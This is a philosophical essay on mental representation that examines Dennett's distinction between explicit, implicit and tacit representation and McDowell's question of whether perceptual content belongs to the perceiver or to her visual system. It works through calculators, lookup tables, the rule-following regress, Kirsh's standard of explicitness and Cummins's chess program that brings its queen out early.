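# Implicit and explicit representation and the content of perceptual experience

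## Representation, content and two questions about them

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Maps, photographs and sentences are familiar examples, and most philosophers of mind would add beliefs and perceptual experiences. Nearly every theory in psychology and cognitive science makes some use of the notion, as Ryder notes in *Problems of representation I* (2009).

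It is often hard to tell what a system represents. A pocket calculator adds correctly although no part of it holds a statement of the laws of arithmetic, so it is unclear whether it represents those laws or just works in accordance with them. Seeing raises a similar doubt. When a person sees a tree, cells in her brain respond to edges and patches of light. Philosophers call what a representation presents its content, and they disagree over whether the content of her experience belongs to her, to the cells or to both. Much of the discussion of the calculator starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and much of the discussion of seeing starts from that of John McDowell, one of Dennett's critics.

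### A map with a misplaced bridge

Suppose a walker's map of a river valley shows a bridge north of the village, but the real bridge crosses the river south of it. The paper and ink are the map's vehicle, the physical structure that carries the content. The content is the way the map presents the valley, including a bridge to the north. The target is whatever someone uses the map to represent, here the actual valley. The map is correct where its content matches its target, so it is wrong about the bridge.

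Dienes and Perner, in *The Many Problems of Representation*, divide thoughts in the same way. One target can be represented with several contents, so a person can think of one man as her boss and as her friend's lover without realising they are the same person. A representation can also have content but no target. Someone who idly imagines a horse imagines it as being a certain way, but there is no actual horse to check the image against.

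The map affects the walker only through its vehicle. Ink reflects light into her eye, and she turns north. Egan illustrates this with an adding machine in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. One physical state of the machine corresponds to 2 and another to 3, and together they cause a state that corresponds to 5. Only the physical states are causes. The numbers enter only through an interpretation that pairs them with states, and the machine counts as an adder because, under that interpretation, its final state always corresponds to the sum.

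The distinction between target and content comes from *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996). Cummins wanted to understand error before offering a theory of representation. His example is a chess program in an endgame. A look-ahead routine considers a short series of moves and has to describe the board as it would stand after them. It instead describes a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the line of play. The target is the position after the moves, because describing that position is the routine's job at that point, and the content is the stalemate. Cummins argues that error is possible only because target and content can vary independently. If a map were always a map of whatever terrain it fitted, the walker's map would be a faultless map of some other valley with a northern bridge, and no map could ever be wrong.

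### Information without error

Smoke carries information about fire, in the sense that A carries information about B when A makes B more likely, or P(B | A) > P(B). Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives this as the meaning of "indication", a standard term in the field. Information of this kind is everywhere, and it can't be mistaken. If smoke from a stage machine makes someone in the audience think there is a fire, the person is mistaken, not the smoke.

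Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, found the same division in ordinary speech. A doctor can't sensibly say that a patient's spots mean measles and then add that the patient doesn't have measles. But someone can sensibly say that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full, and then add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus has room. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Natural meaning is stricter than the probabilistic notion, since spots that mean measles guarantee measles, but neither notion allows for a false sign. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that thoughts resemble the rings because they are meaningful even though they are often false. Unlike the rings, they don't need a convention to give them their meaning.

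Few people now think that causal links alone determine what a state represents, mainly because of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Suppose that a certain brain state occurs when a person sees a cow, and also when she sees a horse on a dark night. The second case looks like a mistake. But if a state represents whatever reliably causes it, the content is "cow, or horse on a dark night", and the state is correct both times.

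Most replies appeal to use or function. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. A forester can read them, but Martínez observes that nothing in the tree does, so they represent nothing to the tree. Ryder describes a city dweller who trims his hedge to block out the skyline exactly. The hedge then has the shape of the skyline, but it becomes a map only if someone uses it as one, for example to pick out the tallest tower. The most popular family of theories, teleosemantics, relies on functions that come from evolution or learning. A heart makes a sound and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, so a heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned. Similarly, a brain state whose function is to indicate cows malfunctions when a horse triggers it, which is how the theory accounts for error.

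### Conforming to a rule and being guided by it

Rules raise a similar difficulty. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the half who were taught it. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour when it describes it truly, but guides it only when it helps cause it. The law of falling bodies, for example, fits the motion of a falling stone without guiding it.

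Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers are in some sense guided by a definite grammar that they cannot state. Quine asked what could count as evidence for this. Suppose that one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. If both allow the same strings, a list of acceptable sentences is no evidence for one over the other. Asking the speakers doesn't help, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. But Quine allowed that speakers might be disposed to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others, and that those dispositions might be evidence for one of the grammars.

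Quine's test of stating the rule cannot be applied to the brain's machinery, since no part of a brain can state a rule as a person can. The causal half of his distinction carries over more easily. Behaviour is rule-conforming when a rule truly describes it, and rule-guided when the system possesses the rule in some form that helps to cause the behaviour. Philosophers have written a good deal about how a system could possess a rule in this way.

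### A person and her parts

The walker turns north because she believes that the bridge is there. This explanation is personal, since it concerns what the whole person thinks and does. An account of how her visual system picks out the edges of the printed lines is sub-personal, since it concerns a part of her. A part of her can represent something that she herself does not notice. Her auditory system, to take an example from Dienes and Perner, might represent a tiny time difference between sounds.

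Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969 and, according to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, used it to defend a style of psychology that was then under suspicion. Psychologists had begun to explain a person's abilities by dividing them among subsystems that "discriminate", "evaluate" or "remember". Critics objected that such words apply only to whole persons, just as water is wet but its atoms are not. They also objected that explaining one intelligent agent by another leads to an infinite regress. Dennett answered that the words are legitimate where the parts behave enough like the whole, and that the regress stops if each agent is replaced by a team of stupider ones, until nothing at the bottom needs a mental description. This is a good answer to the regress, but it implies that mental description stops applying at some level. It leaves open which level that is, and whether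 the description was ever more than a convenience for the levels in between.

Dennett's distinction was between two kinds of psychological explanation. McDowell and others of the "Pittsburgh school" modified it. According to Drayson, they reserve psychological terms for explanations that make a person's thought or action intelligible as rational, and treat sub-personal explanations as causal. Other writers use "sub-personal" more narrowly, for states isolated from conscious reasoning. Arguments that shift between these senses are flawed, and Drayson identifies at least one published argument that makes this shift.

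### Neural networks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes an artificial neural network as many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that measures its strength. A unit's activity is also a number, which depends on the activity of the units that feed into it and on the weights of those connections. Activity passes from input units to output units, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A language model is a large network trained mainly to predict the next token of a text, which may be a word or a piece of one. Early work on image networks suggested that single units stood for visual attributes such as red or a vertical edge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report that many researchers now expect content to be spread across units, so that a pattern over many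 units carries one content and each unit can take part in many patterns.

On that picture, the vehicles are patterns of activity. Dienes and Perner think that the weights can be vehicles too. Training can match weights to lasting regularities in the world, and because the match can fail, the weights can misrepresent. Engineers seldom need to settle such questions. Williams and colleagues note that "representation" in machine learning sometimes covers any intermediate pattern of activity, whatever it does. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this looser usage for engineering purposes but deny that it supports philosophical conclusions. A state that tracks a feature of the world represents that feature only if it also plays the right role in the system.

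### The two questions

Which of the things that a system uses does it also represent? When someone runs to catch a ball, one theory holds that her brain calculates the landing point from the ball's position and acceleration. A rival theory holds that she runs so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which brings her to the right spot without that calculation. As Martínez presents the rival theory, representations play no meaningful role in it. Dienes and Perner think this goes too far, because she does represent the angle at which she is looking up, even though she need not represent the trajectory. Both theories explain a good catch equally well, so we cannot tell from the catch alone what she represents. One attempt to classify such cases is Dennett's division into explicit, implicit and tacit representation.

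The other question is whether the content of perceptual experience belongs to the perceiver or to her visual system. When the walker reaches the river, she sees a bridge in front of her. Her experience has content because it presents things as being a certain way and might be wrong. Scientists in the tradition of David Marr, who modelled vision as computation, also find content in states of the visual system that represent light intensities, edges and surfaces. The walker herself has no beliefs about light intensities. This form of the question goes back to McDowell's paper "The Content of Perceptual Experience", which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprint alongside selections from Marr in *Vision and Mind*. McDowell answers that the perceiver literally has content and that her visual system has it only "as if".

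Both questions depend on when it is literally true that something has content. Ryder uses Dennett's own test to show that nothing is gained by saying a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, since knowing its design lets us predict its behavior just as simply. Ascribing beliefs to a dog that hears the word "walkies", by contrast, makes its behavior much easier to predict. But an ascription may be useful to an observer without being literally true. The map's content is easy to explain, because people give it that content by the way they make and read maps. Nobody reads the walker's nerve cells in this way, so if states of her visual system have content, it must come from somewhere else.

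Egan doubts that facts about the system and its surroundings are enough to determine content. On her view the vehicles are real, but their content is a gloss that theorists add to connect a mechanism with the ability it explains. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out. A scientist interested in how frogs feed themselves may take the state to represent a fly, while one interested in how the frog's eye works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Martínez sees a problem with letting scientists' decisions fix content, because the result is a theory of what a state represents for scientists, when the aim was to find out what it represents for the animal. If Egan is right, what we list as represented by a visual system depends partly on what someone wants explained, and the machinery has content only in something close to an "as if" sense, though her reasons differ from McDowell's.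 If function fixes content, a brain state can have content as literally as a heart has the function of pumping blood, regardless of who is studying it.

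## Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett's paper "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982) distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. It starts with computers and moves on to people. Dennett thought cognitive scientists had paid too much attention to the representations that programmers write and read every day. He argued that computers also represent things in less obvious ways, and that these might matter more in people.

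Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Dennett's three-part definition of explicit representation. The system must contain a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in the place where it can perform its function. The object must have a meaning under some interpretation. And the system must have a mechanism that reads it. A calculator with the laws of arithmetic printed on the back of its case does not explicitly represent those laws, because the print, though it has a meaning, is in the wrong place and nothing in the calculator reads it.

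A system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. In *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, Spitzer (2016) gives the example of a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

If implicit content includes everything that follows from explicit content, a few axioms give a system infinitely many implicit theorems, including some that no machine could derive in the lifetime of the sun. Chandler therefore doubts that implicit content explains anything a system does unless the system can derive it. Dennett had imagined four men who have quite different information about the same murder in Trafalgar Square. Some proposition follows from what each of them knows, and we can predict that all four will say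 yes when asked whether it is true. Dennett took this as a sign that implicit beliefs can help explain behaviour. Chandler replies that the men answer alike only because each of them can work the proposition out when asked. This seems right, and it means that logical consequence alone does little to explain behaviour.

Tacit representation is know-how built into a system's workings, with no vehicle that states it. Dennett introduced it through the pocket calculator.

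### Three calculators

Does a calculator represent the truths of arithmetic explicitly, implicitly or tacitly? When someone keys in 2 + 2, the machine explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, because it holds and reads numerals for them. Its circuitry does the rest. In binary notation 2 is 10, and a typical adding circuit works through the columns from the right. In each column, one group of switches gives a 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and another carries a 1 to the next column if both are. Further switches handle any 1 carried from the previous column. So 0 and 0 give 0, then 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1, and the result is 100, which is binary for 4. No part of the circuit holds the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" or a statement of the rule for carrying.

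The calculator does not implicitly represent the laws of arithmetic either. It would do so only if the laws followed from something it explicitly represents, and it explicitly represents only a few numbers at a time. The numerals 2, 2 and 4 do not imply that a + b always equals b + a. The calculator gets its sums right because engineers who knew the laws built it to conform to them. Dennett calls this tacit representation.

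Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that uses a lookup table. To add 2 and 2, the second machine finds the entry for that pair and copies out the 4 stored there. It explicitly represents that 2 + 2 = 4, because the entry is a vehicle with that content and the machine reads it. The IBM 1620, a computer from 1959, worked partly like this. It looked up the sums of single digits in a table in its main memory, so a program that overwrote the table could make the machine add wrongly. A complete table for numbers of up to eight digits would need 10^16 entries, so a practical machine stores only the hundred sums of two single digits and uses another mechanism to work through the columns. If that mechanism is wired in, the machine represents the single-digit sums explicitly and the method for longer sums tacitly.

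The table does not give the machine the general laws of addition, even implicitly. Its entries, which include 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5, together imply that order makes no difference to the sum of any pair in the table. But they don't imply that this holds for all numbers, because the table contains only finitely many sums.

A third machine, not in Dennett or Spitzer, completes the set. It holds two equations in its memory and has a mechanism for substituting one expression for another. Where S(b) means the next number after b, the equations are:

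a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The machine has no entry for 2 + 2, but it can work the sum out:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

The system represents only implicitly that 2 + 2 = 4 until it writes the result into its memory, after which it represents this explicitly.

| Machine | That 2 + 2 = 4 | A general rule for adding |
|---|---|---|
| Adding circuit | Tacit | Tacit |
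| Lookup table | Explicit | Neither stated nor implied by the table |
| Stored equations | Implicit until the machine works it out | Explicit |

A user who sees only correct answers can't tell which machine is inside the case, but an engineer can find out by interfering with it. If she changes the table's entry for 2 + 2 to 5, the second machine goes wrong only when it has to add 2 and 2. If she changes the second equation, the third machine goes wrong almost everywhere. If she cuts a wire in the adding circuit, the errors follow the layout of the circuit and may not correspond to the loss of any single fact or law of arithmetic. Dennett's distinctions are therefore about how a system is built, and evidence about its insides bears on them even when its behaviour doesn't reveal which kind of system it is.

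### Why a system cannot look up every rule

The calculator shows that a system can follow arithmetic without a stated rule. A well-known regress argument shows that every system that applies rules must do something of the kind. It begins with an assumption that it then refutes:

1. A system can apply a rule only by consulting a representation of that rule.
2. Consulting a representation and acting on it is something a system can do correctly or incorrectly, so it is itself a case of applying a rule.
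3. By the first premise, the system must therefore consult a representation of this further rule before it can use the original one. The same goes for the further rule, and so on without end.
4. No finite system can finish an endless series of consultations before it acts.
5. Some finite systems do apply rules.

So the first premise is false, and at least some rules must operate without the system consulting a representation of them. The machine with the lookup table, for example, has to find the right entry and copy the answer. Its designers could put instructions for finding entries in a second table, but then the machine would need a way of using that table. Eventually the designers have to build a part that responds correctly to a signal without consulting instructions.

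The second premise is the most open to question. But objecting that reading an entry is merely a causal process, with no rule involved, concedes the conclusion, because the process then does the right thing without consulting anything. A rule that covers itself, such as "Follow every rule on this list, including this one", would remove the need for further entries, but the list would still have no effect until something read it.

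The argument goes back to Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise but still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles has to add a fourth premise, and he is still writing when the story ends. Carroll drew no moral, but the dialogue is usually taken to show that adding a rule of inference as another premise cannot replace the step of drawing the conclusion.

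Carroll's puzzle is about what a reasoner is obliged to accept. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle turned it into an argument about intelligence, with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise. His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, held that to act intelligently is to consider some truth or instruction and then put it into practice. Ryle objected that considering is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin. He concluded that knowing how to do things comes before knowing that things are so. *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action* (Bengson and Moffett, 2012) quotes his stated aim, which was to show that many activities display qualities of mind directly, without being intellectual operations or the effects of such operations.

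According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle denied that intelligence requires specific inner acts or the apprehension of truths, and anyone who restates the dispute in terms of mental representations begs the question against him. The version with lookup tables adapts his argument to representations inside a machine, which he was not discussing, so it has to be defended separately. It is stronger than his argument in one respect. An intellectualist can answer Ryle by saying that a person's knowledge guides her without any separate act of considering it. The same reply does not help someone who thinks that a machine must represent all its rules. If a stored rule guides the machine without a further rule for using it, then the machine has an unrepresented ability to use stored rules.

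Fodor, one of Dennett's main opponents, held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. But as Steiner (2005) notes in *Mental Explicitness*, Fodor and his allies agree with Dennett that a system need not represent all its rules explicitly, and they cite the story of Achilles and the Tortoise as the reason. They did require a thought to have an explicit vehicle whenever it helps to cause behaviour.

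The argument leaves open how much a system does without representing it. A computer's processor has a fixed ability to carry out a modest set of elementary instructions, and nearly everything else the computer does, from playing chess to laying out a page, comes from programs that it reads. (In some processors, even the elementary instructions run on a lower-level program called microcode.) The regress rules out a computer whose every ability comes from a program, but a very small wired-in part is enough to stop it. Someone who accepts the argument could still believe that people explicitly represent the whole grammar of their language, or none of it, and only evidence about people can settle how much they represent.

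### How much work may the reader do?

Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a mechanism that reads the vehicle, but does not limit how much work the mechanism may do. That limit matters because equivalent representations can require different amounts of work to answer the same question. In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared different ways of writing the number thirty-seven. The decimal numeral "37" shows the number as 3 × 10 + 7 × 1, while the binary numeral "100101" shows it as a sum of powers of two, 32 + 4 + 1. Both numerals fully specify the number, and a person can convert either into the other. A reader can tell whether a number is a multiple of ten by looking at the last digit of its decimal numeral, but has to do some arithmetic if the number is in binary. Powers of two are easy to recognize in binary because their numerals contain a single 1.

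If the reading mechanism may do any amount of work, then "100101" explicitly represents that thirty-seven is not a multiple of ten. But the two equations in the third calculator then also explicitly represent every sum that the machine can derive from them, which leaves hardly any difference between explicit and implicit representation.

In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as the process of making implicit information explicit. Someone who works out the cube root of 125 moves from a description that is not explicitly about 5 to one that is. The description "∛125" is there on the page and picks out only 5, but it is not explicitly about 5 because a reader has to calculate to get from it to 5. Kirsh concludes that explicitness has more to do with how quickly a system can get at information and use it than with how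 the information is laid out.

He reached this view by asking what makes written words seem so explicit. As Steiner reports, he found four properties. A word has a definite place on the page, it keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence, it has a definite meaning, and people who know the language grasp that meaning directly. Kirsh thought it risky to assume that mental representations share these properties, and replaced them with four conditions on how a system uses its symbols:

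- The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
- It is trivial for the system to identify which symbol it has and what the symbol means.
- The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol is small enough to fall within the attention span of whatever process reads it.
- What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes that it sets off in constant time.

In computer science, an operation takes constant time if the number of steps has a fixed limit, however large the input. A machine can tell whether a binary numeral stands for an odd number by checking the last digit, which takes one step for a numeral of any length. By Kirsh's standard, the numeral therefore makes oddness explicit. Testing whether the number is prime takes more steps as the numeral gets longer, so the numeral does not make primeness explicit. This standard is stricter than Marr's talk of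 making things plain. A binary numeral stands for a power of two if it contains exactly one 1, but a machine that reads one digit at a time has to go through the whole numeral to check this, so for that machine even being a power of two is not explicit.

Whether information is explicit therefore depends on the reader. Someone who has memorized a table of cubes may get from "∛125" to 5 in a single act of recall.

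One objection is that Kirsh's standard is too strict. Chandler points out that reading a formula of logic does not take constant time, and Fodor supposed that thoughts are made of roughly such formulas. Long sentences also generally take longer to understand than short ones, so the standard excludes ordinary sentences, which were the original example of explicit representation. Chandler prefers to call such information potentially explicit until the system extracts it, and explicit once the system has extracted and used it.

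Steiner objects to all views that define explicitness by use, including the one the philosopher Andy Clark developed after Kirsh. His main objection is that they offer a theory of access where a theory of presence is needed. How easily a system can access a piece of information depends on the system's abilities, whereas Steiner wants to know how the vehicle carries the information. He also says that these views exclude too much. The visual system may contain states that have definite vehicles and affect what happens next but that the rest of the mind cannot use, and he thinks such states are explicit. Finally, he says that the views fail to distinguish information that a system could use from information that it is using. A person who knows the capital of France but is thinking about her lunch can easily recall it, though it plays no part in her current thoughts.

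These objections count more against Clark than against Kirsh. Clark measures explicitness by how many different uses a system can make of the information and how easily it can use it, so by his measure a state that only the visual system can use is not very explicit. Kirsh's conditions concern only the process that reads the symbol, which could be another part of the visual system. Steiner grants that Kirsh, unlike Clark, also seems to require a distinct physical vehicle. The point about the capital of France is harder to answer, because information can be quick to find without being in use.

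Steiner proposes that a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it then contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure need not have sharp boundaries. It may be a pattern of activity across many nerve cells that each also help carry other contents, as long as the whole pattern carries just one. This last condition excludes a neural network's connection weights when the same weights store many contents at once, and Chandler reports that many people want to exclude them. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also sets a requirement on structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

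It makes sense to combine the two approaches. Explicit representation requires a vehicle, because otherwise nothing would distinguish it from know-how. Anyone who calls a content explicit should also specify which process reads the vehicle and how much work that takes. For a machine that checks last digits, the binary numeral "100101" explicitly represents that thirty-seven is odd, but not that it is prime.

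### Is tacit representation really representation?

Dennett admitted that he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed to examples and hoped that readers would see what they had in common. His examples include the calculator, an organism whose design suits it to a particular environment, and a chess program that brings its queen out early although none of its instructions refers to this. Chandler complains that these examples do not obviously belong together.

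Even for a calculator, Dennett's term "tacit representation" covers two different cases. One model might have a single block of circuitry for carrying, which it uses whenever it adds, subtracts or multiplies. This component corresponds to the rule for carrying, and an engineer could remove it and put in another. In a second model, the work of carrying might be spread across the machine, so that no one part does it and the machine's behaviour only conforms to the rule. The first model arguably has the rule in some form, but calling the second a case of representation seems to mean only that its designers had the rule in mind. The philosopher Martin Davies later used this difference to develop a stricter notion, on which a rule is tacitly known only if a single internal cause is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule covers.

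It is also unclear which rule a system tacitly represents. On many cheap calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999. The calculator's behaviour conforms exactly to some complicated rule about cutting numbers off after so many digits, and only roughly to the laws of arithmetic. Chandler answers that the calculator's function is to give answers in line with arithmetic, so we should credit it with representing the laws of arithmetic. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but nobody wants to say that they tacitly represent them. Chandler avoids this conclusion by again appealing to function, since a planet has no function that depends on the truth of those laws.

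The philosopher Fred Dretske added a different restriction, which Chandler illustrates with a conditioned rat. The rat has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes, because this brings food. One internal state indicates the light and another indicates that the rat is hungry, but no state indicates that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske held that the rat believes this tacitly, and that a tacit belief must always connect things that the creature explicitly represents. This restriction excludes planets, which explicitly represent nothing, but not the calculator, which has numerals for questions and answers.

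Spitzer argues that tacit representations are representations in the full sense. She borrows a test from Dretske: a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A swimmer who knows how to do a flip-turn has learned something, and Spitzer takes this to mean that the swimmer has information about how to do one, carried by whatever structures underlie the ability. Similarly, a calculator's circuitry contains information about how to do arithmetic, and Spitzer says it has the function of carrying this information because engineers designed it to.

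She then applies the idea to crickets. A female cricket finds a mate by recognising a male's song, turning towards it and walking. Research by Barbara Webb found that the mechanism is much simpler than identifying the song, working out where it comes from and planning a route. It depends on a tube in the cricket's body that best transmits sound at the pitch of her own species' song. Each burst of song makes her turn and walk a little way, and because the song repeats, she can correct her course as she goes. Clark concluded that the cricket manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, since evolution selected it for that purpose.

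This defence is weak because Spitzer gives no reason to think that the adding circuit has the function of carrying information about adding, as Dretske's test requires. Engineers designed the circuit to add. Somebody could learn how to add by taking it apart, but somebody could also learn how to pump blood by dissecting a heart, and few people would say that a heart represents how to pump. Her test for information is also weak, because it relies on an everyday sense of the word that she herself calls vague.

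A further difficulty arises if representations must be able to be incorrect. When a broken switch makes a calculator show 5 for 2 + 2, the display misrepresents the sum. The circuit is faulty, but it is hard to see what we gain by saying that it also misrepresents how to add. Spitzer argues more convincingly that researchers who reject explicit representations still have to explain how a system comes to have the right abilities. We can accept this and use "tacit representation" as a name for those abilities without supposing that anything in the circuit has content.

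### Unconscious does not mean implicit

Psychologists often use "implicit" in a different sense, for knowledge that influences what people do but that they are not conscious of or cannot report. In Daniel Schacter's influential 1987 definition, a person shows explicit memory when she performs a task that requires her to consciously recollect an earlier experience, and implicit memory when an earlier experience improves her performance on a task that doesn't require her to consciously recollect it.

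In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) ask why psychologists don't simply speak of conscious and unconscious memory. Their own account stays close to ordinary usage, in which someone who calls a man a bachelor says explicitly that he is a bachelor and conveys implicitly that he is unmarried. On their definition, a system explicitly represents a fact if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact, and if it can go into a different state when the fact does not hold or is in doubt. The system implicitly represents the supporting facts that must hold for it to know the explicit one.

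Their "implicit" overlaps with Dennett's, since it follows logically from a man's being a bachelor that he is unmarried. But theirs also covers other cases. When a person sees a cat and knows that it is a cat, she may have a state that indicates that this is a cat and no state that indicates that she knows it. Her knowing it does not follow from its being a cat but depends on how she uses the state, for instance by relying on it when she acts, so in this respect the case is closer to what Dennett called tacit.

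Content can be explicit in Dennett's sense even if the person is not conscious of it. In experiments on subliminal perception, a psychologist flashes a word such as "butter" too briefly for people to report it. When she then asks them to name some milk products, they mention butter more often than people who were not shown the word. When she asks which word she flashed, they don't give it, although they do better if she encourages them to guess. Dienes and Perner suggest that these people have a state that explicitly represents the kind of word it was, but nothing that represents that a word appeared. If so, the content has a vehicle, and the process that comes up with milk products uses it. But the flash might only have made the word "butter" easier to produce, by changing the machinery without adding a vehicle. Steiner gives the visual system as another example of explicit content without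 consciousness. Most of its information never becomes conscious, but he thinks that information has its own vehicles.

The reverse also happens. A woman who is asked whether 4,812 is greater than 13 will say yes at once and be conscious of what she is saying. By the test of verbal report, she knew this explicitly. But she very probably had no separate record of it before anyone asked. It followed from other things she knew about numbers, so in Dennett's sense she represented it implicitly. Once she considers the question, she has a vehicle for the answer, and the two senses differ only in how they classify what she knew beforehand.

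People can also describe their own skills without relying on the description to perform them. To stay upright, a cyclist steers in the direction she is starting to fall. Most cyclists do this but cannot say that they do. A cyclist who learns the rule from a book can state it, and so has an explicit representation of it, but she had already kept her balance for years without one.

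## Rules a system follows without representing them

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett offered a counterexample to Fodor's theory that someone who believes a thing has a sentence with that meaning in an inner language. A chess programmer had complained to him about a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting how games would go, because lesser pieces can easily attack a queen that comes out early, and anyone playing the program could count on chasing its queen around the board. The program seemed to act on the belief that its queen should come out early, but it contained no sentence with that meaning.

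A habit like this can easily arise by accident. In Ryder's version of the story, the program scores every possible move and plays the one with the highest score, and no line of the program awards points for bringing out the queen. Suppose it awards a point for every square that one of its pieces could move to next. After both sides advance the pawn in front of their king two squares, White can move the queen to the edge of the board, which raises the number of squares it can reach from four to thirteen. No move by any other piece raises White's total as much. So the program brings out its queen, although its scoring rule treats all the pieces alike.

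Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked in what sense such a program might contain the information that the queen should come out early. He first excluded a case he found boring, in which the program has an instruction to set itself the goal, in certain circumstances, of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen has the highest rating, the machine will write DEPLOY THE QUEEN into its memory during play. It then represents the goal explicitly, even though the programmer never wrote those words. Reading a program is therefore not enough to find out what a system represents, because the system may construct further representations when it runs. Cummins assumed that his machine, which he called CHESS, never constructs a representation of this goal.

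Cummins also allowed information to be false. Smoke cannot carry false information about a fire, but he wanted to say that CHESS has the information that the queen should come out early, even though this is bad advice.

### Information in the order of the steps

Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When the machine reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if it stores no record of this, because otherwise it would not have got that far. Cummins calls this information control-implicit, since it depends on the flow of control, the order in which a machine carries out its instructions. The same instruction at the start of the program would carry no information about the power supply.

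The queen's early moves could have a similar cause. Suppose CHESS searches for a good move with its lowest-rated pieces first and considers the queen only if it finds none. This order should delay queen moves, but the programmer designed the scoring routine for the later stages of the game and made it reward aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lower-rated pieces' moves score too low and the search soon reaches the queen, in effect ruling out every move but a queen move.

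In this version, CHESS judges too soon, in game after game, that no other piece has a good enough move. It makes this judgement simply by going on to consider the queen, and it has no goal of bringing the queen out early. Cummins says this comes close to Dennett's description.

### Information in the surroundings

Directions can lead to a house without stating where it is. Cummins gives the example "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", and points out that nobody could work out the house's location from these words and the starting point alone. Someone with separate directions to Cummins's house and his friend Paul's could not tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both routes or tracing them on a map. But the directions do concern a particular house, since a visitor who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could rightly complain. Cummins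 calls the information about the house's location domain-implicit, because it depends as much on the layout of the streets as on the directions.

CHESS might bring out its queen early for a comparable reason. It might have rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which strong opponents all exploit in much the same way, by creating a position in which CHESS can protect its knights only with its queen. Neither the programmer nor the machine has any aim concerning the queen. Cummins says that if anyone has the goal of getting it out, it is the opponent. He still counts the early queen moves as a flaw in the program, and holds that the flaw is in the program just as the location of his house is in the directions.

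That comparison is imperfect, because directions are supposed to lead to a certain place, so arriving at the bus depot shows that they are wrong. The tactics are supposed to win control of the centre, so where the queen ends up doesn't affect whether they are correct. They cause the queen to come out, but it is doubtful that they carry the information that it should. Cummins himself thinks it misleading to say that this version of CHESS "thinks" it should get its queen out early.

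### Instructions that a system executes

Cummins argues that even if the program did contain the rule IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN, this would not give CHESS the belief that it should deploy its queen early.

Cummins starts his argument with appliance repair. An expert system is a program meant to match the performance of a human expert, and it usually consists of rules for what to do under which conditions. One for repairing appliances might have the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in." Instead of this rule, most people have the belief that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. When the toaster stays cold, they have to reason from this belief to the idea of checking the plug, whereas an expert just checks it. Reasoning from the belief is slower than following the rule and leads to different mistakes. Cummins concludes that the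 rule and the belief are different pieces of knowledge.

A system can have a rule in its memory, where it can look the rule up, or as an instruction in its program, which it carries out without looking anything up. Cummins is willing to say that a system knows a rule stored in its memory. CHESS has the rule of bringing the queen out early only as an instruction. Cummins compares CHESS to a rubber band, which represents the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH only in a degenerate sense. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but CHESS is merely disposed to bring it out early.

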